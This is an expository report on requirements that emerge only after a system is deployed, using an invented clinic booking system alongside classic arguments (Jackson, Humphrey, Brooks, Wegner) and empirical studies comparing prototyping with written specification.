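# Requirements that emerge only once users interact with a deployed system

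## What a requirement is, and three ways one can be missing at the start

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that involves finding out what people need from a system and writing it down so that somebody can build it. Sutcliffe, in *Requirements Engineering*, borrows the software engineer Barry Boehm's description of this work as "designing the right thing", while the rest of software engineering is "designing the thing right". Much of this work happens before anybody has used the system, but people often learn what they need only by using it, which the engineer Watts Humphrey made a principle. Using the system can also change what they need. Evidence on both points comes from laboratory experiments, workplace studies, app reviews, randomised tests on live products and, more recently, trials of language-model agents.

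Suppose a clinic with four doctors and two receptionists records every appointment in a paper diary. The clinic hires a small firm to replace the diary with software, and the firm's developers spend two mornings asking the receptionists how booking works.

A requirement is something a system must do or be to serve the people it is for. At the clinic, one requirement is that no two patients arrive to see the same doctor at the same time. A specification is a written statement of requirements, precise enough to build or test against. The specification for the clinic's system might run to thirty pages and include a line on what happens when a receptionist tries to book a slot that is already taken. A prototype is a partial working version that developers build to learn from. The clinic's could be a single screen on which the receptionists book and cancel appointments for made-up patients, without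 text reminders or a link to the medical records. Deployment is the step that puts a system into real use. At the clinic, it happens on the Monday when the receptionists stop using the paper diary.

The field uses the word more loosely. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) gives "requirement" three senses: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system is to have, and the written record of either. A stakeholder is anyone who influences the requirements or is affected by the system, so the clinic's patients count. Under the first sense, a need that nobody has noticed is not yet a requirement, so nobody has left it out. The definition above is wider because it covers what would serve the receptionists and patients, whether or not they have noticed it. This report's definition of a prototype, however, is narrower than Glinz's because it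 excludes drawings on paper.

### How a system can meet its specification and still fail

The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the environment, the part of the world where people will see and judge the machine's effects. The clinic's environment includes the doctors, the patients, the consulting rooms and the buses that make people late. A specification can cover only the events and states that the machine shares with the world, such as a key press, a message on the screen or a text going out.

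Something has to bridge the gap between the two, and Jackson's answer is a set of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. He writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification and E the facts about the environment. The symbol in the middle means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Suppose R is that no patient arrives to find the doctor busy with someone who has the same appointment time, and S is that the software stops receptionists from booking a slot that is already taken. To get from S to R, the developers need an E, and the obvious one is that every appointment is booked through the system. They can test S for a week and find no fault. But one of the doctors often tells patients when to come back and writes the time only on a card. E is therefore false. If the doctor tells a patient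 to come back on Tuesday at ten, a receptionist can book someone else into that slot, and both patients will arrive at ten even though the software satisfies S.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a fatal accident with the same structure. An aircraft should be able to engage reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway, but control software cannot sense that directly. In Easterbrook's simplified version, the specification therefore relies on pulses from wheel sensors, and the engineers assume that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. In September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. Reverse thrust would not engage, the aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. Easterbrook lists the problem with reverse thrust as a major factor among several.

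In both cases somebody had the right requirement and a wrong belief about the world. Jackson also describes a simpler failure, in which nobody correctly identified the requirements. The clinic could get E and S right for every requirement on its list and still fail because the list is missing some.

The usual checks offer little protection against an incomplete list of requirements. Verification means checking a system against its specification, and a computer can do much of it if the specification is precise enough. Validation means checking the specification against what people need, which takes judgement. But the *SWEBOK Guide*, a handbook of accepted practice in software engineering, describes validation as gaining confidence that the requirements represent people's true needs "as they are currently understood". Glinz likewise measures a specification's completeness against all *known*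 relevant requirements. These definitions are sensible, since nobody can check a document against requirements that nobody knows about. Under them, though, the clinic's specification could pass both checks and count as complete on the day the clinic signs it, and still lack three things.

### Unstated, unformed and induced requirements

An unstated requirement is one that the user already has but has not mentioned. Some of the clinic's patients speak little English, and for years the receptionists have called an interpreting agency after booking each of their appointments. The receptionists forgot to mention this, so the new software has no place to record that a patient needs an interpreter and no prompt to make the call. In the software's first week, a doctor and a patient who share no language meet without an interpreter.

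The waiting list, by contrast, is an unformed requirement, one that the user does not yet hold but would recognise on seeing a suitable option. In the paper diary, a cancellation was one crossed-out line among others. On the screen it is a white gap, and one afternoon a receptionist sees eleven gaps in one week and asks whether the system could offer them to people who are waiting. The idea came to her only when she saw the gaps, so she had not been keeping it back.

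Once the clinic has its waiting list, it can easily fill gaps. A patient who cancels in the morning can often get another slot that afternoon. Within six months, patients expect this and complain when it fails. Under the paper diary, patients who cancelled waited two weeks and considered that normal. Same-day rebooking is now an induced requirement, one that arises because using the system changed the work, the setting or the user.

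These categories are this report's own, meant for comparing evidence that researchers gathered for different purposes, most of them without these categories in mind. The closest published categories are in Ian Sommerville's *Enduring and volatile requirements* (University of St Andrews, 2008), which adapts an earlier classification by Harker and others. Sommerville's "consequential" requirements result from introducing the system, which may change how an organisation works and open up new ways of working. They are close to induced requirements, though at the clinic patients' expectations change more than the way staff work. His "emergent" requirements appear as the customer's understanding grows during development. They match unformed requirements less closely, because a design process can also bring out things the customer already knew, and because the receptionist could just as well have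 noticed the white gaps after deployment.

Sommerville also describes "mutable" requirements, which change because the organisation's environment changes. His example is a hospital that must collect different treatment information when the funding of care changes. These requirements are not included in the three-way sorting because use of the system doesn't cause the change.

Accounts of what goes wrong in software projects often cover only cases like the interpreters. The *SWEBOK Guide* names incompleteness as one of the two main problems with requirements in practice, and describes it as requirements that "exist" but that the engineers never hear about. That description does not fit the waiting list, which no one at the clinic wanted when the developers came to ask, and it fits same-day rebooking even less.

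### What could bring each one to light

Better questions could work in the interpreter case. *Unknown knowns*, the abstract of a panel discussion on requirements, gives four reasons why customers may keep back something they know: to gain some advantage, by accident, because they can't put it into words, or because they don't realise there is anything to tell. The receptionists' silence looks like an ordinary accident. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that people communicate efficiently by leaving out whatever they assume the other person knows, which causes confusion when the assumption is wrong. Everyone at the front desk knows about the call to the agency, but the developers, who have never worked at the desk, may not.

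Asking how booking works invites a summary, whereas asking what the receptionist did between phone calls yesterday would probably have turned up the agency's number. In *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of techniques, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) suggest that interviewers use open-ended questions to reach this sort of knowledge.

Siddiqi and Shekaran (1996), in *Requirements Engineering*, report that the computer scientist Joseph Goguen considered interviews, questionnaires and focus groups inadequate for uncovering tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. He wanted analysts to watch people at their everyday work. An analyst who spent a morning beside the front desk would have learned about the interpreters before anyone wrote code. Watching would help less with a receptionist who deliberately stays quiet because she expects to lose her job to the software.

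The developers would not have learned about the waiting list from the question or the morning's visit, because nobody at the clinic wanted one yet. They could have asked outright whether the clinic wanted one, but then the idea would have been theirs, and the receptionist's yes would have been a reaction to it. Users need something to react to before they can form a requirement like this, and a prototype is one way to provide it. Easterbrook observes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of many new things for the system to do. Sutcliffe describes a real project to build a tool for public health researchers and analysts, in which the team showed users storyboards, then mock-ups and prototypes. The sessions helped the users discuss what they wanted and taught the engineers about the users' work.

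There is some disagreement about how far this goes. In their survey, Sutcliffe and Sawyer rate prototypes as having only "limited potential" for finding what neither the analyst nor the user knows. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and their category is broader than unformed requirements. But they may have a point, because users can react only to what designers choose to show them. In the clinic, the receptionist thought of a waiting list because a developer had chosen to draw cancelled slots as white gaps. If the prototype had closed up the day after each cancellation, there would have been no gaps for her to notice.

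Same-day rebooking is out of reach of both methods. Before deployment there was no expectation for a question to uncover, and a prototype full of made-up patients cannot teach real ones to expect anything. It took months of actual afternoons with actual free slots. Jackson saw the difficulty. Running a system can change its environment in ways that are very hard to predict, he wrote, and he called this notorious for traffic patterns and for human habits and skills. In his notation E has to describe the clinic as it will be once the software is in operation, and the developers would have put into E that a patient who cancels is content to wait a fortnight. A manager who had seen the same thing happen at another clinic might have guessed otherwise. It would have remained a guess until the clinic released the system and somebody watched what patients did with it. (A trial with one of the four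 doctors would count, since that is a release on a small scale.)

All three kinds of missing requirement can surface after deployment, and they look alike on a list of user requests, so the timing of a complaint does not show which kind is behind it. Telling them apart requires knowing whether anyone already had the need before the system went live and, if not, whether users would have recognised it if shown the option then. The clinic example is clear because it is invented, but in real cases there is often no good record of either, and people's memories of what they used to want do not help much. An older dispute about whether people discover their preferences or create them also complicates the distinction between unstated and unformed requirements.

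### Instructions to an agent

Here, an agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

An instruction to an agent is also a specification, usually a very short one. Suppose the clinic's manager types that a doctor is away on Thursday and that her patients should move to next week. The agent finds nineteen appointments, moves them all and texts the patients. It has followed the instruction, but two of those patients will now arrive without the interpreters who were booked for Thursday. Jackson expects a specification to give the implementer enough to work from without further knowledge of the environment. The manager's sentence gives the agent much less than that, so it has to get the rest from its training, from whatever records it can open, or by asking her.

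Asking might well reveal the requirement about interpreters. It is less likely to reveal that the manager would rather keep the urgent cases this week and give them to another doctor, if she only thinks of this when she sees the nineteen new dates in a column.

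## Arguments that interactive software cannot be fully specified in advance

In *A Discipline for Software Engineering* (1995), Watts Humphrey wrote that the requirements for new software "will not be completely known until after the users have used it", and he called this the requirements uncertainty principle. In the surrounding passage, quoted in the memorial blog post *Humphrey's Requirements Uncertainty Principle* (2010), he explains why most descriptions of requirements are poor, and he blames neither users nor designers. He sees design as finding a workable solution to an ill-defined problem. No set procedure can do this, but he thinks a rigorous and explicit design process can identify the uncertainties and help to resolve them early.

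The weak reading of the principle is that some requirements surface only in use, whatever the reason. The strong reading is that some would stay hidden until then however long anyone studied the users beforehand. The weak reading is very hard to refute because, given the word "completely", one overlooked requirement among thousands is enough to make it true. A careless team will also confirm it more often than a careful one. The strong reading matters more to whoever is paying, because if it holds, another month of interviews will not find those requirements.

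Humphrey's advice to resolve uncertainties early assumes that early work can resolve some of them, but it leaves open whether others can be resolved only through use. A morning at the front desk would have revealed the clinic's interpreters, so they support only the weak claim that requirements can be missed in advance. Same-day rebooking is much better evidence for the strong claim that some requirements cannot be known before use. The waiting list supports the strong claim only if trying a prototype counts as use.

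Some software developers treat the principle as settled, although the passage contains no measurements. Redgate's *Some “Laws” of Software Development* reports that Jeff Sutherland, who co-created the Scrum method of building software in short cycles, discusses "Humphrey's Law" as one of three laws. Whether it deserves to be called a law depends on the arguments for it, most of which came from other writers.

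### What clients cannot say and what building teaches

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) writes that "the client does not know what he wants." He explains that clients usually don't know which questions need answers and have almost never thought about the problem in the detail that a specification needs. Even a request to make the software work like the old paper system is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. People also find it hard to imagine complex software in action. A receptionist could read thirty pages about a booking screen and still have little idea what using it on a Monday morning will be like.

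Brooks then goes further, calling it "really impossible" for a client, even with an engineer's help, to specify a modern product completely, precisely and correctly "before having built and tried some versions" of it. This claim is weaker than the strong reading, because a client can try versions before deployment. Brooks's remedy is rapid prototyping, so he evidently expects prototypes to reveal much of what Humphrey expects use to reveal. But his own description of a prototype suggests that a client who tries one will learn little about what she needs when something goes wrong, because it performs the main tasks but typically makes no attempt to handle exceptions or respond correctly to invalid input.

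Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, uses the abbreviation IKIWISI for "I'll know it when I see it", which closely describes a client's unformed requirement. The phrase also suggests that seeing a system may be enough, in which case a good demonstration could reveal the requirement without deployment. Boehm presents IKIWISI as a recent development that helped to unsettle an older approach, in which requirements had to be complete before design and programming began. But fourteen years earlier, Brooks had already described the assumption that one can specify a satisfactory system in advance as "fundamentally wrong".

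Boehm's title also refers to COTS, or commercial off-the-shelf software. Brooks's account of payroll packages suggests that a company may not know how firmly it holds a requirement until it sees what keeping it would cost. In the 1950s and 1960s, study after study found that companies would not use ready-made payroll packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s the packages were in wide use, although neither they nor the companies' needs had changed much. Computers, however, had become far cheaper. The buyer of a two-million-dollar machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not, and adapted the payroll procedure to the package.

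Developers also learn from building. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, opposed the claim that developers should finish the specification before starting the program, and gave two arguments that the two activities must overlap. Suppose the clinic's developers choose a text-message service and find that it accepts replies. Nobody had asked for a way to cancel by text, but it would now take almost no work to add, so they put it in the specification. They then find that the service sends nothing after nine in the evening, so they remove a line promising instant confirmation. They could discover both facts before any patient used the system, so the overlap is a reason to start building early but has little bearing on what only use can reveal.

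Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), give seven reasons why nobody derives a program neatly from a statement of requirements. One is that the people who commission software don't know exactly what they want and can't tell developers everything they do know. Another is that projects change for outside reasons. The other five would apply even if the requirements were perfect. For example, developers discover facts midway that force them to backtrack, and they bring favourite ideas from other projects.

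Parnas and Clements conclude that developers should fake a perfectly rational process by writing the documents it would have produced and correcting them as they learn. Mathematicians similarly publish polished proofs that leave out the wrong turns. Where a requirement is still unknown, developers should leave an explicit gap in the document and design as if that part will change. The evidence for the method is a single example, a 1978 requirements document for the A-7E, an American attack aircraft. Testers were still using the document to choose their tests years after the software went into service.

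Campbell (2010), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, writes that American defence programmes can proceed only after officials have approved their requirements, so people under pressure settle open questions arbitrarily and leave their doubts out of the document. Campbell adds that deploying a product often changes what users think they need and what they think is possible. Brooks had already observed that people who like a program's basic function invent new uses for it and then press for extensions. Researchers in human–computer interaction call this loop between tools and the work people do with them the task–artifact cycle. This cycle is the best support for the strong reading, because nobody can find a requirement by studying users who do not have it yet. But Campbell and Brooks are both generalising from experience, and neither measures how often use changes requirements.

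Ziv, Richardson and Klösch made a much broader claim in 1996. *Premises and Hypothesis*, part of Ziv's 1997 doctoral dissertation, restates it as a maxim: "Uncertainty is inherent and inevitable in software processes and products." Another part, *Software Uncertainty Modeling*, gives the reasons: people make software for other people, and people misjudge things and make mistakes. The maxim covers testing and code as well as requirements, so it could be true even if no requirement ever emerged through use.

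Ziv and Richardson (1997), in *Constructing Bayesian-network models of software testing and maintenance uncertainties*, quote Humphrey's principle and list uncertainties about requirements, such as who the real users are and how well the requirements document represents their needs. Developers could answer many of these questions by investigating before deployment. Ziv and Richardson propose recording the uncertainties as probabilities and updating them as evidence arrives, an approach they tried on software for a DNA sequencer. Like Parnas and Clements, they treated uncertainty as a reason to keep better records.

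### Wegner's argument from interaction

None of these writers offered a proof, but the computer scientist Peter Wegner thought he had one. In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, a draft that a journal published in 1997, Wegner (1996) argues that interactive systems are more powerful than algorithms and cannot be fully specified.

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has all its input on a tape before it starts. It accepts nothing from outside while it computes.
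2. An interactive system takes input as it runs, from an environment it does not control, and its output depends on what came before. The balance of a bank account depends on every earlier deposit and withdrawal.
3. No finite tape can represent the input, because somebody outside can always add to it. Wegner therefore treats the input as an infinite sequence of symbols.
4. Nobody could list all such sequences one after another, even with endless time and an alphabet of only two symbols. Mathematicians call a set like this non-enumerable.
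5. A logic is complete if its rules generate every true statement about its subject, and it is possible to list the statements that rules generate. Since nobody can list the computations of an interactive system, Wegner concludes that no complete description of it exists.

Wegner recommends partial specifications, one for each way of using the system. An airline reservation system would have separate ones for travel agents, passengers, desk staff and other users. Wegner argues that developers could often prove that such a system does some particular right thing, but could not in general prove that it never does a wrong one. He presents the difficulties with specification that Brooks described as a consequence of this result.

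The argument fails between the fourth step and the fifth, because a short rule can cover more cases than anyone could list. One of Wegner's own examples is a machine that repeats every message it receives. If xₙ is the nth message in and yₙ the nth message out, its specification is

yₙ = xₙ for every n

and this settles what the machine does with every infinite sequence of inputs. It is true that most conceivable patterns of response have no finite description. But the same is true of functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, which involve no interaction at all, and nobody commissions software in the hope of getting an indescribable function.

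Wegner's pessimism about ruling out wrong behaviour also goes too far. Let bₜ(d, s) be the number of bookings for doctor d in slot s after the clinic's software has carried out t operations, one at a time. The developers want to guarantee that

bₜ(d, s) ≤ 1 for every t, d and s

The diary starts empty, so no slot has more than one booking when t is 0. If the software adds a booking only to an empty slot, and cancelling only lowers the count, no operation can raise a slot's count from 1 to 2. The rule therefore holds for as long as the clinic runs the software, whatever the receptionists type. Wegner qualified his claim with "generally", and some systems may well be beyond this kind of proof, but a short proof is enough for this interactive system.

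Engineers had a working method for specifying interactive software well before Wegner wrote. Parnas and Clements describe specifying each output's value as a mathematical function of the state and history of the system's environment, and they give the A-7E document as a complete example.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, reply to a later paper by Wegner and Eberbach and dispute the claim that interaction goes beyond what Turing machines can do. They imagine a computer that records every keystroke it ever receives on paper tape. A second, identical computer that reads the tape passes through the same states and produces the same output. They also show how to make an ordinary Turing machine interactive by having it return to its starting state wherever it would halt, keep its working notes and read more input. Finally, they point out that specification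 languages such as Z and VDM can describe computations that no machine could finish, so a limit on what machines can compute would not have to limit what people can specify.

A teaching note, the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, calls Wegner's arguments "all faulty in one respect or another", though its author thinks there is a good idea in Wegner's paper. The paper tape may point to that idea, because it records what people typed and nobody could have had a copy on the first day of use. Cockshott and Michaelson themselves allow that a machine open to the outside world can take in information that was never in its program.

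The clinic's developers can specify how the software responds to every possible sequence of key presses without knowing which sequence will occur or whether the receptionists will like the responses. Wegner's argument is about the specification (S in Jackson's notation), while Humphrey's principle is about the requirements (R). A limit on writing S would not show that R is unknowable. Nor would being able to write S show that R is known, since software that provably never double-books can still have no place to record an interpreter.

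### The case for specifying first

Some engineers think that calling requirements unknowable is an excuse for poor preparation. In *I Desperately Need Stinkin' Requirements* (2010), Ganssle wrote that requirements had changed little in his more than 35 years of working with embedded systems, the computers inside other devices. He allowed for tweaks, extra requests and the occasional upheaval, but said the changes engineers complain about more often come from gathering requirements badly and coding too soon. He searched several universities' course catalogues and found no computer science or electrical engineering course with "requirements" in its title or description.

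This is one engineer's recollection, without counts, and in hindsight almost any late requirement can look like the result of poor gathering. But Ganssle's contrast between embedded systems and web design is plausible. Many of the requirements for a washing machine's controller come from the drum, the motor and the water supply, which stay much the same however long people use the machine. Humphrey and Ganssle may both be right about the software they knew best.

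In *Specify First or Build First*, Kwan and Berry surveyed the few empirical studies they could find on the question. One covers 25 NASA projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope. At the extremes of the data, projects that spent 4% of their development cost on preliminary study had overruns of as much as 165%, while those that spent 23% had overruns of as little as 20%. Kwan and Berry point out that longer study may simply produce better cost estimates, which would reduce overruns even if it uncovered no additional requirements.

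In a study at British Aerospace, two teams specified the same security gateway, a device that decides whether a message goes out on a secure or an insecure line. One team used conventional methods, and the other also wrote part of the specification in VDM's formal language. The formal team asked the customer about 60 questions, and the conventional team asked about 40. Data accounted for 31% of the formal team's questions and exceptional conditions for 14%, compared with 10% and 8% for the conventional team. Having to write precisely seems to have made the engineers notice gaps in what they had been told. The formal approach took about 25% more effort, and the study did not follow the effects into later development. But a prototype of the kind Brooks describes leaves out exceptional conditions, so a careful document may reveal them better than an early demonstration.

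Teams that rely on one technique may also underestimate how much they can learn by preparing. *Requirements Uncertainly* (2005) describes a field study in which techniques for reducing uncertainty about requirements brought tangible success only when teams used several at once. If a team held only interviews and was surprised later, the surprise may still have been avoidable.

Kwan and Berry also describe a control system for a national power plant. A shortage of money kept delaying the start, so the analysts used the time to revise the requirements twice. While writing the second version, they realised that building from the first would have been disastrous. The finished system came in on budget, though almost six months late. The extra study clearly helped, but the third version also drew on other people's years of use, because it assumed that the system would use mature software already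 running in power plants elsewhere.

The same complication appears in the survey's case of WD-Pic, a drawing program that Lihua Ou developed for Daniel Berry, her customer and a co-author of the survey. Berry asked for the specification in the form of a user manual. He was a stubborn customer, by the survey's account, and had her revise the manual until it was right. She wrote eleven versions and feared that the schedule could not be saved.

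| Phase of WD-Pic | Planned months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 | 1 |
| Requirements | 2 | 4.9 |
| Design | no separate entry | 0.7 |
| Implementation | 4 | 1.7 |
| Testing | 2 | 1.7 |
| Buffer | 1 | none |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Ou had planned four months for coding, but it took 1.7. She finished on time, and within the same ten months she also moved the program from Sun Solaris to Windows, which was not in the plan.

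The WD-Pic project is about as strong as a single case can be in favor of specifying first. But Berry had already used prototypes by earlier students, which, according to the survey, made him extremely aware of his requirements. The case therefore also supports Humphrey's position, since the careful specification came after the customer had used earlier versions. Even then, the manual needed three more revisions during coding and another during testing. The project had only one customer and one developer, and finishing on time does not show whether the program's users later wanted something that the manual lacked.

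Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that specifying and prototyping both succeed because developers are thinking carefully through the problem for the second time when they write the final program. WD-Pic had both the prototypes and the manual, so it cannot show whether the prototypes, the manual, or the second pass itself shortened Ou's coding. Finding out would take several teams building the same product, some from written specifications and some from prototypes, as in an experiment at UCLA.

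## Controlled experiments comparing prototypes with written specifications

In 1982, seven teams of graduate students at UCLA spent ten weeks writing the same program. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared the four teams that wrote specifications first with the three that built a prototype first.

The program was an interactive version of COCOMO, Boehm's published method for estimating the cost of software projects. The user describes each part of a planned system by its size and by 16 attributes, such as the skill of the staff, and the program estimates the time and effort required. The students could take the formulas and tables from Boehm's book, but they had to design the user interface, which made up at least two-thirds of the code. Most of the open questions were therefore about how people would use the program, which Kwan and Berry suggest may have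 favoured prototyping.

The specifying teams submitted a requirements document in week 3 and a design document in week 6. The prototyping teams wrote neither, but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5. The course leaders commented on all of this work, and every team finished with a running program and manuals.

Boehm and colleagues rated the programs themselves. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) reports that Boehm's team tried each program as a group, then individually, and scored it from 0 to 10 on four criteria. One was robustness, meaning protection against crashes and lost data. Another was ease of learning, which took the manual into account.

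| Average per team | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Prototyping minus specifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (lines of code) | 3,391 | 2,064 | −1,327 |
| Effort (person-hours) | 584 | 325 | −259 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | −1.30 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | −1.24 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | +1.42 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | +1.18 |

Boehm and colleagues concluded that prototyping gave roughly equivalent performance with about 40% less code and 45% less effort. The scores on the four criteria add up to 18.17 for specifying and 18.23 for prototyping, so the programs are nearly equal if every criterion has the same weight, though a user who had lost data in a crash might weigh them differently.

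Both groups wrote about six lines of code an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time mainly by writing smaller programs. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would happily add a sentence to the document for a new feature, while a prototyping team had a better sense of the work involved and would promise the feature only if time allowed. Some of the extra code presumably went into functions that the raters liked, since the specified programs scored 1.3 points higher on functionality. Writing a specification can evidently bring out many possible requirements, though nobody checked whether users would have wanted these.

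Accounts differ on which group wrote code faster. Mathiassen and colleagues give 5.8 lines an hour for specifying and 6.3 for prototyping, which fits the sizes and hours in the table. Kwan and Berry reverse these figures, and *Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) also reports lower output per hour for prototyping. Averaging each team's own rate could reverse the order, so the discrepancy may not be a simple error. Either way, the difference is small and not statistically significant.

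The difference in total effort is much larger, but prototyping may not explain all of it. The specifying teams had eleven members in total and the prototyping teams had seven. The specifying students worked about 212 hours each and the prototyping students about 139, which reduces the saving from 44% to 34%. The prototyping students also had more experience with Pascal, the language they used, averaging 18 months against 7 for the specifying students. With so few teams, one very good programmer could change the result. Kwan and Berry mention a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

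None of these figures is a count of requirements. The closest evidence is the prototyping teams' lead of 1.42 points on ease of use and 1.18 on ease of learning. A course leader who read that the user "enters 16 attributes in a form" might not have objected, but probably would have after typing all 16 into a prototype and having to start again because of one mistake. That objection would have revealed an unformed requirement. But the students were also using their own prototypes and could have noticed the same problem themselves. Nobody used the finished programs to estimate the cost of a real project, so the experiment could hardly have produced an induced requirement.

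### Mixing the two methods at Aalborg

In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues had two teams at Aalborg University, with five students in total, write the same program. The teams used both specifications and prototypes, following Boehm's Spiral Model, which divides a project into cycles. In each cycle, the team sets objectives, looks for the uncertainties that most threaten the project, resolves them with a document or a prototype, and plans the next cycle.

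The programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. These scores are higher than those of either UCLA group on every criterion. (Kwan and Berry give the UCLA scale as 1 to 7, but one Aalborg program received 8.33 for functionality under the same rating procedure, so 0 to 10 is more likely.)

The improvement cannot all be credited to mixing the methods. The Aalborg students had better programming tools and fewer competing courses, and they helped design and evaluate the experiment. They also spent an average of 743 hours per team, more than twice as long as the UCLA prototyping teams. Two of the three raters had supervised the Aalborg students, and the third, Thomas Seewaldt, had worked on both experiments.

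Mathiassen and colleagues accept that the absolute scores are hard to compare, and put more weight on the pattern of scores. Robustness was the prototyping teams' lowest score at UCLA, but had the highest average at Aalborg. However, the Aalborg averages combine two rather different teams. One scored 6.00 for functionality and 8.00 for robustness, while the other scored 8.33 and 7.67. One team also wrote code twice as fast as the other. Aalborg had no specifying-only or prototyping-only teams, so we can't separate the effect of mixing the two approaches from everything else that had changed since 1982.

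Mathiassen and colleagues use what they call the principle of limited reduction to explain why combining prototypes with written specifications should work. In software design, they distinguish complexity, the amount of relevant information developers already have to deal with, from uncertainty about whether the information they need is available and reliable. Analysis reduces complexity by leaving things out, but developers then cannot be sure that their simplified picture matches the world. Experiments reduce uncertainty by producing new information, which adds to the complexity.

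The developers at the clinic might assume that every appointment has one patient and one doctor. This shortens the specification, but somebody has to check whether couples ever come in together. If the developers instead let both receptionists try a prototype, they might get forty comments, some contradictory, and need a document to sort them out. Reviewing a specification can therefore be seen as a kind of experiment, and planning as a kind of analysis that prototyping needs.

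This is useful advice, but the two experiments hardly test it. Mathiassen and colleagues explain the UCLA results by saying that the task was only moderately complex and somewhat more uncertain, which suited prototyping, but they made this judgement after the results were in. A proper test would require rating several tasks for complexity and uncertainty beforehand and predicting which mixture would do best on each.

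### Thinking the problem through twice

Users' reactions may contribute less to the success of prototypes than the ease-of-use scores suggest. If Berry and Wing's explanation is right, developers could produce a better program by working through the problem a second time, even if no user saw the prototype.

Berry and Wing's version of the idea requires that a machine check the first pass. Software tools can check a formal specification for consistency and help prove that it has the properties its writers want. A prototype has to compile and run. Both checks make it hard for developers to gloss over awkward cases. They therefore expect less from a specification that no machine has checked or a prototype thrown together carelessly.

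Berry and Wing support the explanation with lists of successful projects, with Unix among the prototyped ones, and call their conclusions conjectures. They chose to look only at successes. If many failed projects also had a careful first pass, we could learn little from the lists about why the others succeeded. Berry and Wing also say that the UCLA experiment does not strictly fit their definitions, because its specifications were not necessarily machine-checked and, in their view, it never went beyond the prototype to a production version.

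Even so, the UCLA scores are compatible with part of their explanation. The two groups' totals were nearly identical, as one might expect if a careful first pass mattered more than its form. But the specifying group scored higher on functionality and robustness, while the prototyping group scored higher on the two measures of ease. If those differences are real, the form of the first pass matters too.

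A later experiment fits the idea of a second pass better. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) gave people little time for a design task and let only some of them iterate several times. Those who iterated did better. Newcomers to the task who iterated did as well as people who had done it before but did not iterate, so repetition seems to have made up for missing experience. However, the experiment did not test written specifications, and a careful second draft on paper might have helped too.

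An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having every team build a prototype but letting only half of them show it to users. If the final programs were equally good, the benefit would have come from the developers' own thinking. If the teams that showed their prototypes did better, and could trace the improvements to particular comments, users' reactions would explain the difference. This experiment would be easy to add to a course like the one at UCLA.

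### Evidence from companies

Studies of working developers avoid the artificial setting of an experiment but lose most of the control. Berry and Wing summarise a 1984 study by Alavi, who interviewed users and systems analysts about prototyping and more traditional methods. The interviewees thought prototyping helped users and designers communicate. Users also seemed more satisfied with the accuracy and helpfulness of the prototyped systems' output. But Alavi concluded that prototyping innovative systems with poorly understood requirements takes skilled people, and that prototyping may not be useful in some cases.

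User satisfaction is valuable, but users may rate a system more favorably because they helped shape it. Alavi's interviews do not show which requirements the prototypes uncovered, or whether the analysts could have found them by asking users.

In a 2001 study that Kwan and Berry summarise, Alan MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti looked for a link between early prototypes and better products, using data on 29 products from 17 internet software companies. A panel of 14 industry observers judged each product against similar ones. Products tended to score better if their developers got market feedback earlier. Early feedback, the effort spent on overall design and the developers' experience of earlier product generations together accounted for 54.2% of the variation in quality. The companies had to recall what percentage of each product was working when customers first saw it, and there is no standard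 way to measure this.

MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues (2003), in *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices*, surveyed managers of 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard. They measured how early a prototype was by the share of the final functions it contained when customers first saw it. In their statistical model, a typical application project that showed customers a prototype with 40% of the functions, the median, had 35.6 customer-reported defects a month per million lines of new code over the first year after launch. With 20% of the functions, the defect rate fell to 26.0 and output rose from 18.1 to 26.5 lines per person per day.

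Projects whose requirements document was more complete before coding began were more productive. But this link disappeared once the model included early prototypes and daily builds, in which developers combine and compile all their code every day. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that customers' reactions to an early prototype can supply the information that a complete specification would otherwise contain. That is plausible, but the data are correlational. A product that divides neatly into parts may be easier to show early and to build without defects, and a good manager may bring about both early prototypes and fewer defects.

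The defect figures come from customers who were using the products, but the figures do not show whether a reported defect was a programming mistake or a requirement that everyone had missed.

The experimental results are compatible with figures from W. Gruhl at NASA headquarters that link more preliminary study to smaller cost overruns. Those figures seem to favour longer preparation, but a preliminary study can examine possible solutions and their feasibility as well as produce documents. Gruhl's percentages measure how much the projects spent on study, but not whether a prototype or another month of writing would have been the better use of the money.

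Kwan and Berry discuss two British systems that still had faults after unusually careful specification. One was SHOLIS, a naval system dealing with the limits for operating helicopters from ships. Engineers wrote a formal specification for it and proved that the specification was consistent. The proofs uncovered 16% of all the faults the project found. Later tests of the whole running system uncovered another 21.5%, most of which came from errors in the requirements. Running the system seems to have exposed mistaken requirements that the consistency proofs had missed.

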